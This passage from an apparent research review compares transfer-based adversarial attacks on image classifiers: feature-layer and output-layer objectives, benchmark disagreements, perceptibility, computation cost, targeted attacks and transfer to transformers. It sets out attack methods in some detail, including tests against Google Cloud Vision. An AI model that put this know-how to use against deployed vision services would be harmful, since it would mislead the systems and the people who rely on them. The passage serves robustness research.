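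Other feature-layer attacks did much worse. One that only moves an image's features towards those of another image fooled DenseNet121 61.8% of the time, compared with 79.6% for the plain iterative attack.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data they did not know. FIA changed the service's top label on 74% of images, random resizing on 65% and momentum on 61%. They used only 100 images per attack, so the nine-point gap between FIA and random resizing could be due to chance.

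The benchmark by Wang and colleagues also uses ResNet-50 as the substitute. It runs every untargeted iterative attack for ten steps and adds momentum to feature-layer and input-transformation attacks, unless a method has its own way of updating the image. It uses the same 1,000 test photographs as the FIA paper.

The averages that Wang and colleagues print include the substitute itself and five defended systems, and several do not match the rows they summarise. The averages below cover only the seven undefended targets:

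| Attack | Objective | Average of seven targets | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | Output | 19.6% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | Output | 34.3% | 14.5% |
| FIA | Features | 39.4% | 12.6% |
| NAA | Features | 40.4% | 19.5% |
| Random resizing (DIM) | Output | 50.9% | 27.5% |
| P2FA | Features | 79.6% | 43.7% |
| BFA | Features | 80.7% | 52.7% |
| Block shuffling (BSR) | Output | 84.5% | 54.3% |
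| Flatness search (MEF) | Output | 86.7% | 68.4% |
| OPS | Output | 96.5% | 90.6% |

In this test, FIA performs about as well as momentum and worse than random resizing. Two newer feature-layer attacks, BFA and P2FA, succeed about twice as often as FIA, but several output attacks beat both. The best is OPS, which averages gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed versions of the image. Its success rate averages 91.2% across all thirteen models, even with the defended ones included.

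### Why do the benchmarks disagree?

The two benchmarks share two target architectures, Inception v3 and a vision transformer, so it is possible to set the results side by side:

| Attack | Inception v3, Zhao | Inception v3, Wang | Transformer, Zhao | Transformer, Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 43.6% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 7.5% |
| Momentum | 55.8% | 37.4% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
| Random resizing | 69.8% | 57.1% | 36.9% | 27.5% |
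| Intermediate Level Attack | 72.3% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| NAA | 85.0% | 38.2% | 55.0% | 19.5% |
| FIA | 88.4% | 40.2% | 61.8% | 12.6% |

Every attack does worse in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, but momentum loses 17 to 18 points while FIA loses 48 to 49. Something made transfer harder for all of them, and either that or something else hurt FIA far more.

The number of steps cannot explain the gap for the momentum attack, which had ten in both benchmarks. It probably isn't the main reason for FIA's fall either, although FIA had 50 steps in one benchmark and ten in the other. The original FIA experiments used nearly the same protocol as Wang and colleagues, with ten steps of 1.6/255, momentum and the same photographs. With ResNet-152 as the substitute, FIA fooled Inception v3 on 85.3% of images and the momentum attack on 57.2%. Wang and colleagues, using ResNet-50, got 40.2% and 37.4%.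 Since the original experiments also used momentum, adding it is unlikely to have caused FIA's fall.

The choice of images does not seem to explain why success rates are lower in Wang and colleagues' benchmark than in Zhao and colleagues'. Zhao and colleagues kept only photographs that four networks labelled correctly, which are probably easier than average to classify and so harder to attack. Wang and colleagues' success rate also counts images that the target got wrong before the attack. Both differences should make Wang and colleagues' rates higher.

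This leaves the substitute's weights and the attacked layer as the main candidates. Researchers have trained ResNet-50 in many ways, some of which, such as heavy use of Mixup, make a model a much worse substitute. In describing their settings, Wang and colleagues name the architecture but not the weights. If their ResNet-50 was trained in one of these ways, that could explain why even the plain attack transferred so badly, but this is a guess.

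The choice of layer could explain why FIA lost more than the momentum attack, which targets the output and so has no layer to choose. A poor choice of layer in ResNet-50 greatly weakens feature-layer attacks. Wang and colleagues leave such details to their published code, so their paper does not show whether they used a worse layer. The best layer could also differ between the two sets of weights. To separate these causes, someone would have to run FIA at every layer on both sets of weights, with everything else fixed.

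The benchmarks also include different competing attacks. The input transformations and momentum attacks in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark all date from 2018 to 2021. Even if FIA's lead over them is real, it doesn't show how FIA compares with BSR, MEF or OPS, which came later.

### The best attacks of each kind

A third benchmark, *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), supports Wang and colleagues' finding that the best output attacks beat the older feature-layer ones. It compared 30 transfer attacks on ImageNet, using five substitutes and 17 targets, three of them adversarially trained. In the highlighted results, which use ResNet-50 as the substitute, the best untargeted attack was SIA, an output attack that cuts the image into blocks and transforms each block differently. The best feature-layer attack was NAA. Averaged over categories, though, attacks on features had improved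 about as much as attacks that transform the input, stabilise the gradient or alter the substitute.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether the choice of images affects the ranking of the attacks. The ranking stayed consistent across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. This is another reason to doubt that image selection caused the disagreement over FIA.

*BlackboxBench* covers methods only up to 2023, so it does not include BFA or P2FA. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, SIA averages 81.0% over the seven undefended targets and BFA averages 80.7%. The best feature-layer attacks now seem to transfer about as well as the best output attack of 2023, but newer output attacks transfer better still.

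Combining methods may help more than choosing between them. Zheng and colleagues tested 98 pairs of attacks and found that most pairs were stronger than either attack alone. The best pair, which reached 78.5%, combined SIA with an ensemble that averages several models' logits. Neither method attacks features. But a feature objective can also work together with input transformations. In the original FIA test, adversarial examples made on Inception v3 fooled VGG-16 71.4% of the time with FIA alone and 82.4% of the time with PIDIM added.

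Trained generators offer a separate comparison. These are networks that learn to produce perturbations, and researchers can train them to change either the substitute's output or its features. The results are again mixed:

| Generator | Trained to change | Benchmark | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | Output | Zhao | 65.1% | 34.8% |
| CDA | Output | Zhao | 97.8% | 82.1% |
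| BIA | Features | Zhao | 88.2% | 50.3% |
| GAPF | Features | Zhao | 99.2% | 72.5% |
| CDTP | Output | Wang | 95.9% | 38.3% |
| LTP | Features | Wang | 98.8% | 53.5% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that feature losses are better for generators. GAPF, which uses a feature loss, did better than GAP, but the best generator they tested against the transformer was CDA, which uses a modified output loss. The generators differ in more than their losses, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of attacking features.

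### Are feature-layer attacks more visible?

In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, FIA had higher success but also changed the images more visibly. One measure of visibility was peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the average squared change to the pixels. The reported ratios correspond to a typical change of about 10 steps on the 0 to 255 scale for the plain attack and for random resizing, 12 for FIA and 15 for momentum. All four attacks had the same limit of 16 steps.

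Two other measures compare images by the features that a neural network computes from them:

| Attack | Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | Distance between image sets (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| Random resizing | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| Momentum | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| NAA | 0.207 | 109.4 |
| FIA | 0.225 | 139.5 |

Lower numbers mean the changes are less visible. FIA does especially badly on the second measure, scoring twice as high as random resizing. But an attack designed to disturb one network's features will probably disturb another's too, so measures that use network features may exaggerate how visible the changes are to people. The pixel measure avoids this problem and still shows a modest gap between FIA and random resizing.

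Zhao and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images. They judged the images made by generators to be the worst in quality. All the pairs came from ten photographs, and the students already knew about adversarial examples, so the study is weak evidence of what an unsuspecting viewer would notice.

### Does success at 16/255 show a shared weakness?

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, questions the standard test. It argues that a perturbation at 16/255 may damage the image so much that many models fail even if they share no weakness. An untargeted test counts any wrong answer, so its results don't show whether the models failed because of this damage or because of a shared weakness.

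The researchers repeated several attacks at a quarter of the usual budget. They used ResNet-50 as the substitute and three targets: a newer convolutional network (ConvNeXt-B) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-B). The average success rates were:

| Attack | Objective | 16/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | Output | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| P2FA | Features | 30.2% | 5.5% |
| MEF | Output | 49.4% | 8.6% |
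| BFA | Features | 51.4% | 6.9% |
| OPS | Output | 71.9% | 14.3% |

BFA is slightly ahead of MEF at the larger budget and slightly behind at the smaller one. These gaps are too small to mean much, but they are consistent with *BlackboxBench*, which found that FIA and NAA need a larger budget than most attacks to do well. *BlackboxBench* attributes this to their attempt to change meaningful parts of the image. An attacker with a small budget therefore has less reason to choose a feature-layer attack.

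P2FA also did much worse in the new test than in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where it nearly matched BFA. The ranking changed even though the new test used attack implementations from Wang and colleagues' library. The choice of targets may explain the difference.

The sharp drop in success at 4/255 does not prove that the attacks succeeded at 16/255 by damaging the images. If two models share a weakness, a perturbation a quarter as large will exploit it only about a quarter as much, and many images will stay on the correct side of the target's decision boundary. A better control would add noise of the same size and texture that was not optimised against any model. If this noise caused few errors, damage to the images could not explain the attacks' success.

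The amount of pixel change cannot fully explain why some attacks transfer better than others, which counts against the simplest version of the damage theory. The plain attack could change pixels by up to 16/255 but fooled the three targets on only 6.2% of images. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the momentum attack changed the pixels more than FIA did but fooled the vision transformer half as often. Some patterns may still be more damaging than others of the same size.

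Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks and input transformations spread the wrong labels fairly evenly over the classes. With feature-layer attacks, the wrong labels were more concentrated, and the most common were classes with rich textures, such as "brain coral" and "jigsaw puzzle". These attacks may add a texture that many models recognise, which would be a less surprising similarity between the models than a hidden weakness.

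The critique is more convincing about the choice of substitute. When the substitute was an adversarially trained Swin-B instead of an ordinary ResNet-50, the plain iterative attack fooled four ordinary models on 78.5% of images at 16/255. That is higher than the average for any of the specialised attacks made on ResNet-50, including OPS, although the target models were slightly different. In this test, changing the substitute made more difference than choosing between attacking outputs and attacking features. The paper takes this as a sign that the standard protocol overstates transfer. The result also fits the earlier evidence that robust substitutes direct an attack towards features that other models use.

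### How much computation does each attack need?

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can compute very different numbers of gradients. In ten steps, momentum computes 10 gradients. FIA computes about 40, including 30 for its masked copies, and each covers only part of the network. PGN, the flatness attack, computes 40 per step, or 400 in total. Wang and colleagues give all three attacks ten steps, and PGN averages 75.7% over the seven undefended targets, compared with 39.4% for FIA. Part of that lead may come from using ten times as many gradients.

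In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, FIA worked better than random resizing against the vision transformer and needed fewer gradient computations. Random resizing computed five gradients at each of 50 steps, or 250 in total. FIA computed about 80, assuming it used its usual 30 masked copies.

Some of the strongest methods also need training before the attack starts. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks which fine-tune the substitute were among the best, but noted that they require extra computation. A generator also needs training, but it can then perturb each image in one forward pass. None of the three benchmarks ranks attacks that use equal amounts of computation, so it is unclear from them whether OPS would still beat BFA if both computed the same number of gradients.

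## What changes when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer?

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model outputs the wrong label the attacker chose. Feature-layer attacks were far better at this for a while. Attacks on the output caught up when researchers ran them for longer, resized the image at random and replaced cross-entropy with a simpler loss.

### Evidence for one class

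An attacker may be able to stop a classifier from labelling a photograph "goose" just by weakening the evidence for a goose. Getting the label "fire truck" requires adding evidence for a fire truck, and the target model has to respond to that evidence as the substitute does.

In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) ran a targeted output attack with momentum on ResNet-50 and tested the resulting images on DenseNet-121. DenseNet-121 misclassified 44.7% of the images but output the chosen class on only 3.0%. If the wrong labels had fallen evenly on all 999 wrong classes, the chosen class would have come up on about 0.04% of images. So some evidence for the chosen class did transfer, but usually too little to outweigh the other classes.

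The original label tends to return when an adversarial example is transferred to the target model, which makes targeted attacks harder. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Enhancing targeted transferability via suppressing high-confidence labels* that labels with high confidence on the substitute model are likely to keep high confidence on the target model.

Success also depends on which class the attacker targets. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) ranked all 1,000 classes by their probability for the unaltered image. Their best attack succeeded 83.8% of the time when the target was the second most probable class and 52.8% when it was the least probable. With cross-entropy loss, the rate fell from 89.9% to 25.1%.

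They also removed the perturbation limit and found that the resulting images showed recognisable traces of the target class. They concluded that targeted transfer relies on robust features that people can also see, whereas fragile patterns are enough for an untargeted attack. But this is weak evidence about attacks at 16/255, because an attack with no limit can produce visible shapes. In the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, small targeted perturbations carried enough information about the new class to train another network.

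### The Activation Attack

The simplest source of evidence for a class is a picture of it. The Activation Attack, from *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, takes a photograph x_t of the target class and solves

minimise ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x_t)‖₂ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where hₗ is the output of the substitute's layer l. This is close to the method of Sabour and colleagues, but it uses ten steps of the momentum attack and aims at transfer. The researchers kept a small library of photographs for each class. From the target class's library, they picked the photograph whose features were furthest from those of the original image.

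The attack assumes that the deep layers of the substitute and the target have learned similar features, and that the classes lie in similar directions from one another in both models. If moving from "dog" towards "plane" in the substitute's features moves the target's features towards "ship", the attack causes an error, but not the intended one.

The attack worked well on CIFAR-10. With DenseNet-121 as the substitute, ResNet-50 as the target and a budget of about 18/255, its targeted success rate was 32.6 percentage points higher than that of the momentum attack on the output. Its success rate on ImageNet was low.

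A single photograph represents a class poorly. A picture of a goose on a lake has features for water as well as for a goose, and the attacker optimizes the adversarial image to match both, so the result depends heavily on which photograph the attacker picks.

### The Feature Distribution Attack

The Feature Distribution Attack replaces the single photograph with one of the small classifiers that Inkawhich and colleagues also used to measure disruption. Each has two hidden layers of 200 units and learns from many photographs. The most successful version of the attack solves

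maximise p(t | hₗ(x′)) + η · ‖hₗ(x′) − hₗ(x)‖₂ / ‖hₗ(x)‖₂,

where p(t | hₗ(x′)) is the small classifier's probability for the target class t. The second term rewards moving away from the original features.

The lake no longer matters much, because the classifier was trained on images of geese in many settings. But the attacker has to train these small classifiers, and covering all 1,000 classes at one layer takes 1,000 of them, although an attacker who wants only one class needs only one per layer.

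The follow-up paper adds up this objective over several layers and can include the substitute's own output:

maximise Σₗ λₗ [p(t | hₗ(x′)) + η · dₗ] − γ · L(f(x′), t).

Here dₗ is the relative feature distance from the previous formula, the weights λₗ add up to 1, and L is the cross-entropy for the target class.

To test it, Inkawhich and colleagues chose 15,000 photographs that both models labelled correctly and attacked each one towards five random classes. Every row below therefore summarises 75,000 attacks from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255:

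| Objective | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| Output only, with momentum | 44.7% | 3.0% |
| One feature layer | 90.3% | 19.4% |
| One feature layer and cross-entropy | 84.4% | 40.3% |
| Five feature layers and cross-entropy | 90.9% | 57.9% |

The output also contributes a good deal, although this result seems to strongly favor features. Adding cross-entropy to one feature layer raised targeted success by 21 points, slightly more than adding four more feature layers did.

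### Longer runs and a different loss

Zhao, Liu and Larson argued that earlier work had stopped output attacks too early. Untargeted attacks reach their best transfer within a few steps, but targeted ones keep improving for much longer. They also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, −z_t, which simply raises the target class's logit. All their attacks combined momentum, blurred gradients and random resizing. The table shows targeted success from ResNet-50 at 16/255:

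| Loss and target | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, DenseNet-121 | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit loss, DenseNet-121 | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |
| Cross-entropy, VGG16 | 17.3% | 27.3% | 30.4% |
| Logit loss, VGG16 | 24.0% | 55.7% | 62.7% |

At 20 steps, the choice of loss hardly matters on DenseNet-121. After 300 steps, the logit loss is 30 points ahead, and its 72.5% success rate is well above the five-layer attack's 57.9%.

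The number of steps and the choice of loss explain only part of the difference. Cross-entropy reached 26.9% in 20 steps here, compared with 3.0% in ten steps in the earlier test. Much of that increase probably comes from random resizing, which the earlier baseline lacked. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that resizing alone gave substantial targeted transfer, while momentum or blurring alone made little difference.

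The choice of substitute still matters a great deal. After 300 steps, the logit loss reached only 13.2% on DenseNet-121 with VGG16 as the substitute and 5.3% with Inception v3.

### How the cross-entropy gradient fades

For a targeted attack, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the target class's logit is p_t − 1, where p_t is that class's probability on the substitute. The derivative of the logit loss is always −1. If only one other class is in contention, the two compare as follows:

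| Target-class probability | Lead over the other logit | Cross-entropy gradient | Logit-loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | −0.001 | −1 |
| 0.9999 | 9.2 | −0.0001 | −1 |

An attacker who stops once the substitute gives the target class a probability of 0.99 may stop far too early for transfer. Suppose the target class's logit starts 10 behind the leading class's on both models, and half of any gain on the substitute carries over to the target model. At a probability of 0.99, the target class has gained 14.6 on the substitute but only 7.3 on the target model, where it is still 2.7 behind. The target model's label changes only when the gain on the substitute passes 20. By then the substitute's probability is about 0.99995 and the cross-entropy gradient has shrunk to −0.00005.

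Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the advantage of the logit loss to this fading of the gradient. But a momentum attack rescales every gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient should make no difference, except through rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the target class's part of the gradient disappears.

The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction. Suppose the substitute gives the target class a probability of 0.99, one rival 0.008 and all other classes combined 0.002. After rescaling, the gradient with respect to the logits is (−1, 0.8, 0.2) for cross-entropy and (−1, 0, 0) for the logit loss. Cross-entropy therefore uses part of the perturbation budget to lower the substitute's strongest rival class, which may not be the strongest rival on the model under attack.

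Zhao, Liu and Larson also tried the Carlini–Wagner loss, which raises the target class's lead over the highest-scoring other class and doesn't fade in the same way. It did consistently worse than the plain logit loss, which fits the explanation above.

However, lowering the other classes' logits can still help. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples and found that the logit loss kept increasing the target class's lead, although it also raised the logits of other classes. The paper proposes ways to widen the lead, such as dividing the logits by a constant before computing cross-entropy. Dividing by 5 would turn a lead of 4.6 into 0.92 and a probability of 0.99 into 0.72, so the gradient would fade much later. A follow-up, *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), reports that a related adjustment to the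 logits beats the logit loss.

Fading may also have affected the Feature Distribution Attack, since the attack trains the image against a small classifier's cross-entropy. In the original paper, the distance term had a weight of one millionth, yet including it raised the success rate from 12.6% to 24.3% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. A term that small would normally change the gradient's signs only where the main term has almost vanished.

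### The missing direct test

Zhao, Liu and Larson could not run the multi-layer attack because its code was not public. They compared the methods only on images that start as random noise and have no perturbation limit, a setting from the earlier paper. With the same number of steps, a four-layer feature attack with cross-entropy reached 65.8% on DenseNet-121, compared with 69.3% for cross-entropy alone and 84.1% for the logit loss.

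This shows that an output attack can beat a feature attack that has no advantage in running time. It doesn't show what would happen at 16/255 if the feature attack also had 300 steps and random resizing.

The output attacks were also tested on Google Cloud Vision, using four substitutes together. The service returned the target class, or one with a similar meaning, for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy. Each loss removed the correct label from the service's answers for 51 images, so the choice of loss affected only the targeted result.

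### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their benchmark, namely that changing intermediate features consistently beats changing the final logits. They gave every targeted attack 300 steps, so the objection about short runs does not apply. But their own figures do not support the conclusion. The averages below leave out the substitute, ResNet-50, and the five defended systems:

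| Attack | Where it measures the loss | Average of seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | Output | 77.6% |
| Everywhere | Output | 54.0% |
| Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) | Output | 47.6% |
| Logit loss | Output | 14.6% |
| Logit Margin | Output | 14.4% |
| Feature-space fine-tuning (FFT) | Features, after another attack | 9.2% |
| Po+Trip | Output | 6.4% |
| BFA | Features | 3.7% |

Wang and colleagues cite CFM, FFT and Po+Trip as the attacks that change intermediate representations, but Po+Trip doesn't use intermediate features, since its loss measures distances between the logits and the labels. Of the three, only CFM beats the logit loss. L2T and Everywhere, which transform the input image, beat every other attack in the table.

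BFA was one of the best feature-layer attacks in the untargeted tests, but it reached the chosen class on only 24.8% of images even on the substitute, which suggests that it is poorly suited to targeted attacks. Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* why such methods are hard to convert. FIA and NAA use the true label to pick out important features, which tells the attacker which features to disrupt but not which ones would produce the chosen class. The Intermediate Level Attack needs an existing adversarial example to follow.

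Wang and colleagues' test may also understate how well the logit loss works. On the substitute model, where an attacker has exact gradients, the attack reached the chosen class for only 57.2% of images. On VGG-16 it did so for 22.8%, compared with 62.7% in Zhao, Liu and Larson's experiment. Wang and colleagues recommend newer public ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation. If they used those weights in this test, the augmentation could explain part of the difference, as it might in the untargeted tests.

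### Mixing features is not attacking them

CFM's result depends on what happens inside the network, so it is easy to see why Wang and colleagues group it with feature attacks. The method comes from Byun, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples*. It works as follows:

1. Run a batch of unaltered images through the substitute and store their features at the deeper layers.
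2. At each attack step, select each of these layers with probability 0.1.
3. In the selected layers, replace the current features h with (1 − α)h + αh_c, where h_c comes from a random stored image and α is a random number between 0 and 0.75 for each channel.
4. Compute the logit loss from the resulting output and update the pixels.

Stored features from the original image pull the prediction back towards the true class, while those from another image pull it towards a third class. The perturbation has to produce the target class despite this interference, which should make it rely on a wider range of features.

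CFM still maximises the target class's logit, so it is a decision-layer attack. It uses feature changes as noise during the calculation, much as random resizing uses changes to the image.

The test by Byun and colleagues isolates the effect of mixing well because the two attacks differ only in whether they use CFM. Both use the logit loss and random resizing, with ResNet-50 as the substitute. Averaged over the nine other models, CFM raised targeted success from 44.0% to 72.0% and increased the time per image only from 3.29 to 3.72 seconds. Mixing features also worked much better than mixing pixels. On a harder set of ten targets, with a slightly robust substitute, CFM averaged 61.9%, while Admix, which blends whole images, averaged 37.0%.

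Liang and colleagues add small perturbations to the substitute's features. At each step, the attack adjusts these perturbations to weaken the current adversarial example, then adjusts the image's pixels to overcome them. This raised CFM's average success rate from 74.6% to 77.4%, with the substitute included in the average. Too much interference makes the attack fail. Mixing clean features into every eligible layer at once reduced the substitute's accuracy on ordinary images to 3.8% and the attack's success rate to almost zero.

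There is good evidence that targeted attacks benefit from disturbing intermediate features during optimisation, but it doesn't show that attackers should measure success by those features.

### Adding a feature objective to a finished attack

FFT is more directly relevant because it uses a feature objective. It starts from an adversarial example made by another attack, then strengthens the features at one middle layer that support the target class and weakens those that support the original class.

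Zeng, Chen and Peng (2024), in *Enhancing targeted transferability via feature space fine-tuning*, say that comparing FFT directly with the logit attack makes no sense, because most of the result depends on the starting attack. The proper test is the same attack with and without FFT. They compared 200 ordinary steps with 160 ordinary steps and ten of fine-tuning, which take about the same time. ResNet-50 was the substitute:

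| Attack | Inception v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.9% | 44.9% | 30.5% |
| Cross-entropy, then FFT | 9.0% | 60.4% | 49.3% |
| Logit loss | 9.1% | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Logit loss, then FFT | 15.8% | 75.3% | 64.1% |

The feature objective helped in every case, though it added only 2 to 7 points after a long run with the logit loss. On DenseNet-121 and VGG16, switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss helped more than adding FFT to cross-entropy.

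*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) improves the fine-tuning by averaging its intermediate images. These images tend to circle the edge of a flat region of the loss, so their average lies closer to the middle.

### Generators trained for a target class

An attacker who wants the same label on many images can instead train a generator. TTP trains one for each target class, so that the substitute's outputs for the perturbed images resemble its outputs for real images of that class. Like the Feature Distribution Attack, TTP learns from many examples, but it compares them at the substitute's output.

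Zhao, Liu and Larson tested TTP against the logit loss on ten target classes. The substitute was either one ResNet-50 or a group of four ResNets:

| Budget and substitute | Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255, one model | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| 16/255, one model | Logit loss | 75.9% | 72.5% |
| 16/255, four models | TTP | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16/255, four models | Logit loss | 99.4% | 97.7% |
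| 8/255, four models | TTP | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8/255, four models | Logit loss | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP was slightly better with one substitute at the usual budget, and much worse with four substitutes at half that budget. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that its perturbations rely on large, recognisable patterns of the target class, which a small budget does not allow.

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, TTP averages 36.6% over the seven undefended target models, while M3D, a newer generator, averages 61.9%. M3D trains against two classifiers at once and penalises disagreement between them, so the generator is less likely to exploit the quirks of either one.

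Training one generator for many classes avoids training a separate one for each label, but the generator then needs the target class as an input. Liu, Peng and colleagues point out that most such generators receive the class as a simple one-dimensional code, which loses visual detail and encourages overfitting to the substitute. They found that targeted transfer depends on both the quality and the quantity of the target-class features available to the generator.

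## How different can the target be from the substitute?

Most of the attacks described so far used one ImageNet classifier as the substitute and another as the target. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, distinguishes transfer to a different architecture from transfer to a model trained on different data or for a different task. Each of these changes seems to weaken attacks on the output more than attacks on features. A classifier of indoor scenes has no logit for "goose", but it may still respond to some of the same edges, textures and parts as the substitute. Any advantage from attacking features should therefore grow as the target becomes less like the substitute.

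### From convolutional networks to transformers and back

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer then mixes information between tokens, a step called self-attention.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, measured how much such differences matter. They ran 12 attacks on up to seven substitutes and tested the images on 18 models of four types. Besides convolutional networks and transformers, these included spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses, and dynamic networks, which look at a small version of the image first and then at selected patches. The table shows how many of the images that fooled the substitute also fooled the target, at 16/255:

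| Target | ResNet-50, plain attack | ResNet-50, random resizing | ViT-B/16, plain attack | ViT-B/16, random resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 49.0% | 85.4% | 11.4% | 38.8% |
| Inception v3 (convolutional) | 12.2% | 43.5% | 7.8% | 31.8% |
| ViT-S/16 (transformer) | 3.8% | 12.1% | 57.6% | 87.8% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 2.9% | 8.8% | 14.0% | 53.4% |
| Spiking ResNet-34 | 53.8% | 66.5% | 57.3% | 68.7% |
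| Dynamic ResNet-50 | 7.7% | 16.9% | 7.9% | 19.8% |

Transfer between the two main types is poor, and how poor depends on the direction. With random resizing, images made on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 36.7% of the time, while images made on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 only 7.1%.

The type of network is a rough guide to how different a target is from the substitute. The dynamic network is built from ResNet-50 blocks, yet the plain attack on ResNet-50 transferred to it less well than to Inception v3. Swin-B is a transformer like ViT-B/16, but it processes patches in shifting windows, and the plain attack on ViT-B/16 seldom fooled it. The spiking network failed more than half the time whichever substitute the attacker used. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the network's fragility, so a high transfer rate doesn't always mean two models are alike.

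Of the 12 attacks, only the Intermediate Level Attack has a feature objective of the kind compared here. With DenseNet121 as the substitute, it beat SGM, an output attack that favours gradients through skip connections, on convolutional and spiking targets but lost to it on transformers and dynamic networks. This is the opposite of what we would expect if attacking features helped more when the target is less like the substitute, though it is only one pair of attacks. The ranking of output attacks also depends on the target. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, LinBP beat SGM on DenseNet121 (92.9% to 84.6%) but lost to it on ViT-B/16 (9.5% to 13.4%).

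Yu and colleagues also counted how many of the 18 models, including the substitute, each image fooled. Images made with random resizing on DeiT-B/16, another transformer, fooled the most models, 9.5 on average, but only 5.3% of these images fooled all 18.

### Why patches and attention weaken transfer

Suppose a transformer uses patches 16 pixels wide and the image moves 8 pixels to the right. Every patch now contains half of one old patch and half of its neighbour, so every token changes. A convolutional filter mostly produces the same response, 8 pixels further to the right.

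Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that this makes a transformer's gradients unstable. They compared the gradients in the region shared by two overlapping crops of an image. The cosine similarity fell below 0.1 once the shared area was less than 80% of the total area the crops covered. ResNet-50's gradients kept a similar pattern when the overlap was large. A perturbation that fits one patch grid may therefore have little effect on a network with a different grid or none, although this experiment compared crops within one model, not across models.

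Yu and colleagues found that transfer between transformers was especially high when their patches were the same size. But training can matter more. Zhao, Li and colleagues tested an attack on a CLIP image encoder with 14-pixel patches. Its transfer score was 0.45 on a CLIP model with 16-pixel patches and 0.12 on DINOv2-Large, which also has 14-pixel patches but was trained without captions.

Attention adds a second source of gradients peculiar to the substitute. The output for token i is

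oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ,

where vⱼ is computed from token j and the attention weight aᵢⱼ sets how much it counts. When the image changes slightly, the output changes by

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · (change in vⱼ) + Σⱼ (change in aᵢⱼ) · vⱼ.

An attack called Pay No Attention (PNA) ignores the second sum during backpropagation, in effect treating the attention weights as fixed. It still attacks the output, but relies less on details specific to the substitute's attention.

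Self-Ensemble (SE) uses the class token, an extra token that gathers information for the final classifier. It passes the class token from every block, not just the last, to that classifier and maximises

Σₗ L(C(cₗ(x′)), y),

where cₗ is the class token after block l and C is the final classifier. SE falls between the two kinds of attack in this comparison, because it reads intermediate features but scores them by class. The Feature Distribution Attack does something similar with small classifiers that the attacker has to train.

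Yu and colleagues added both methods to random resizing on ViT-B/16:

| Target | Random resizing | With SE | With PNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 38.8% | 61.8% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 36.7% | 47.4% | 51.1% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 63.8% | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| Swin-B | 53.4% | 49.9% | 58.1% |

In their own results, SE reduced transfer to Swin-B and the larger ViT-L/16 with all five attacks they combined it with, which contradicts their conclusion that both methods improve transfer to every target. Reading the intermediate layers improved transfer most for VGG16, a very different network, and reduced it for some other transformers. PNA, which reads only the output, also improved transfer to networks very different from the substitute, and by more than SE on ResNet-50.

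### Targets with different training data and classes

When the target has learned different classes, a targeted attack has an obvious problem: the substitute may have no logit for the class the attacker wants. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, solve this with a proxy class:

1. Send ordinary photographs from each of the substitute's classes to the target and record its labels.
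2. Find the substitute class whose photographs the target most often labels as the wanted class. If the target labels many lizards as snakes, "lizard" can stand in for "snake".
3. Attack the substitute, aiming at the proxy.

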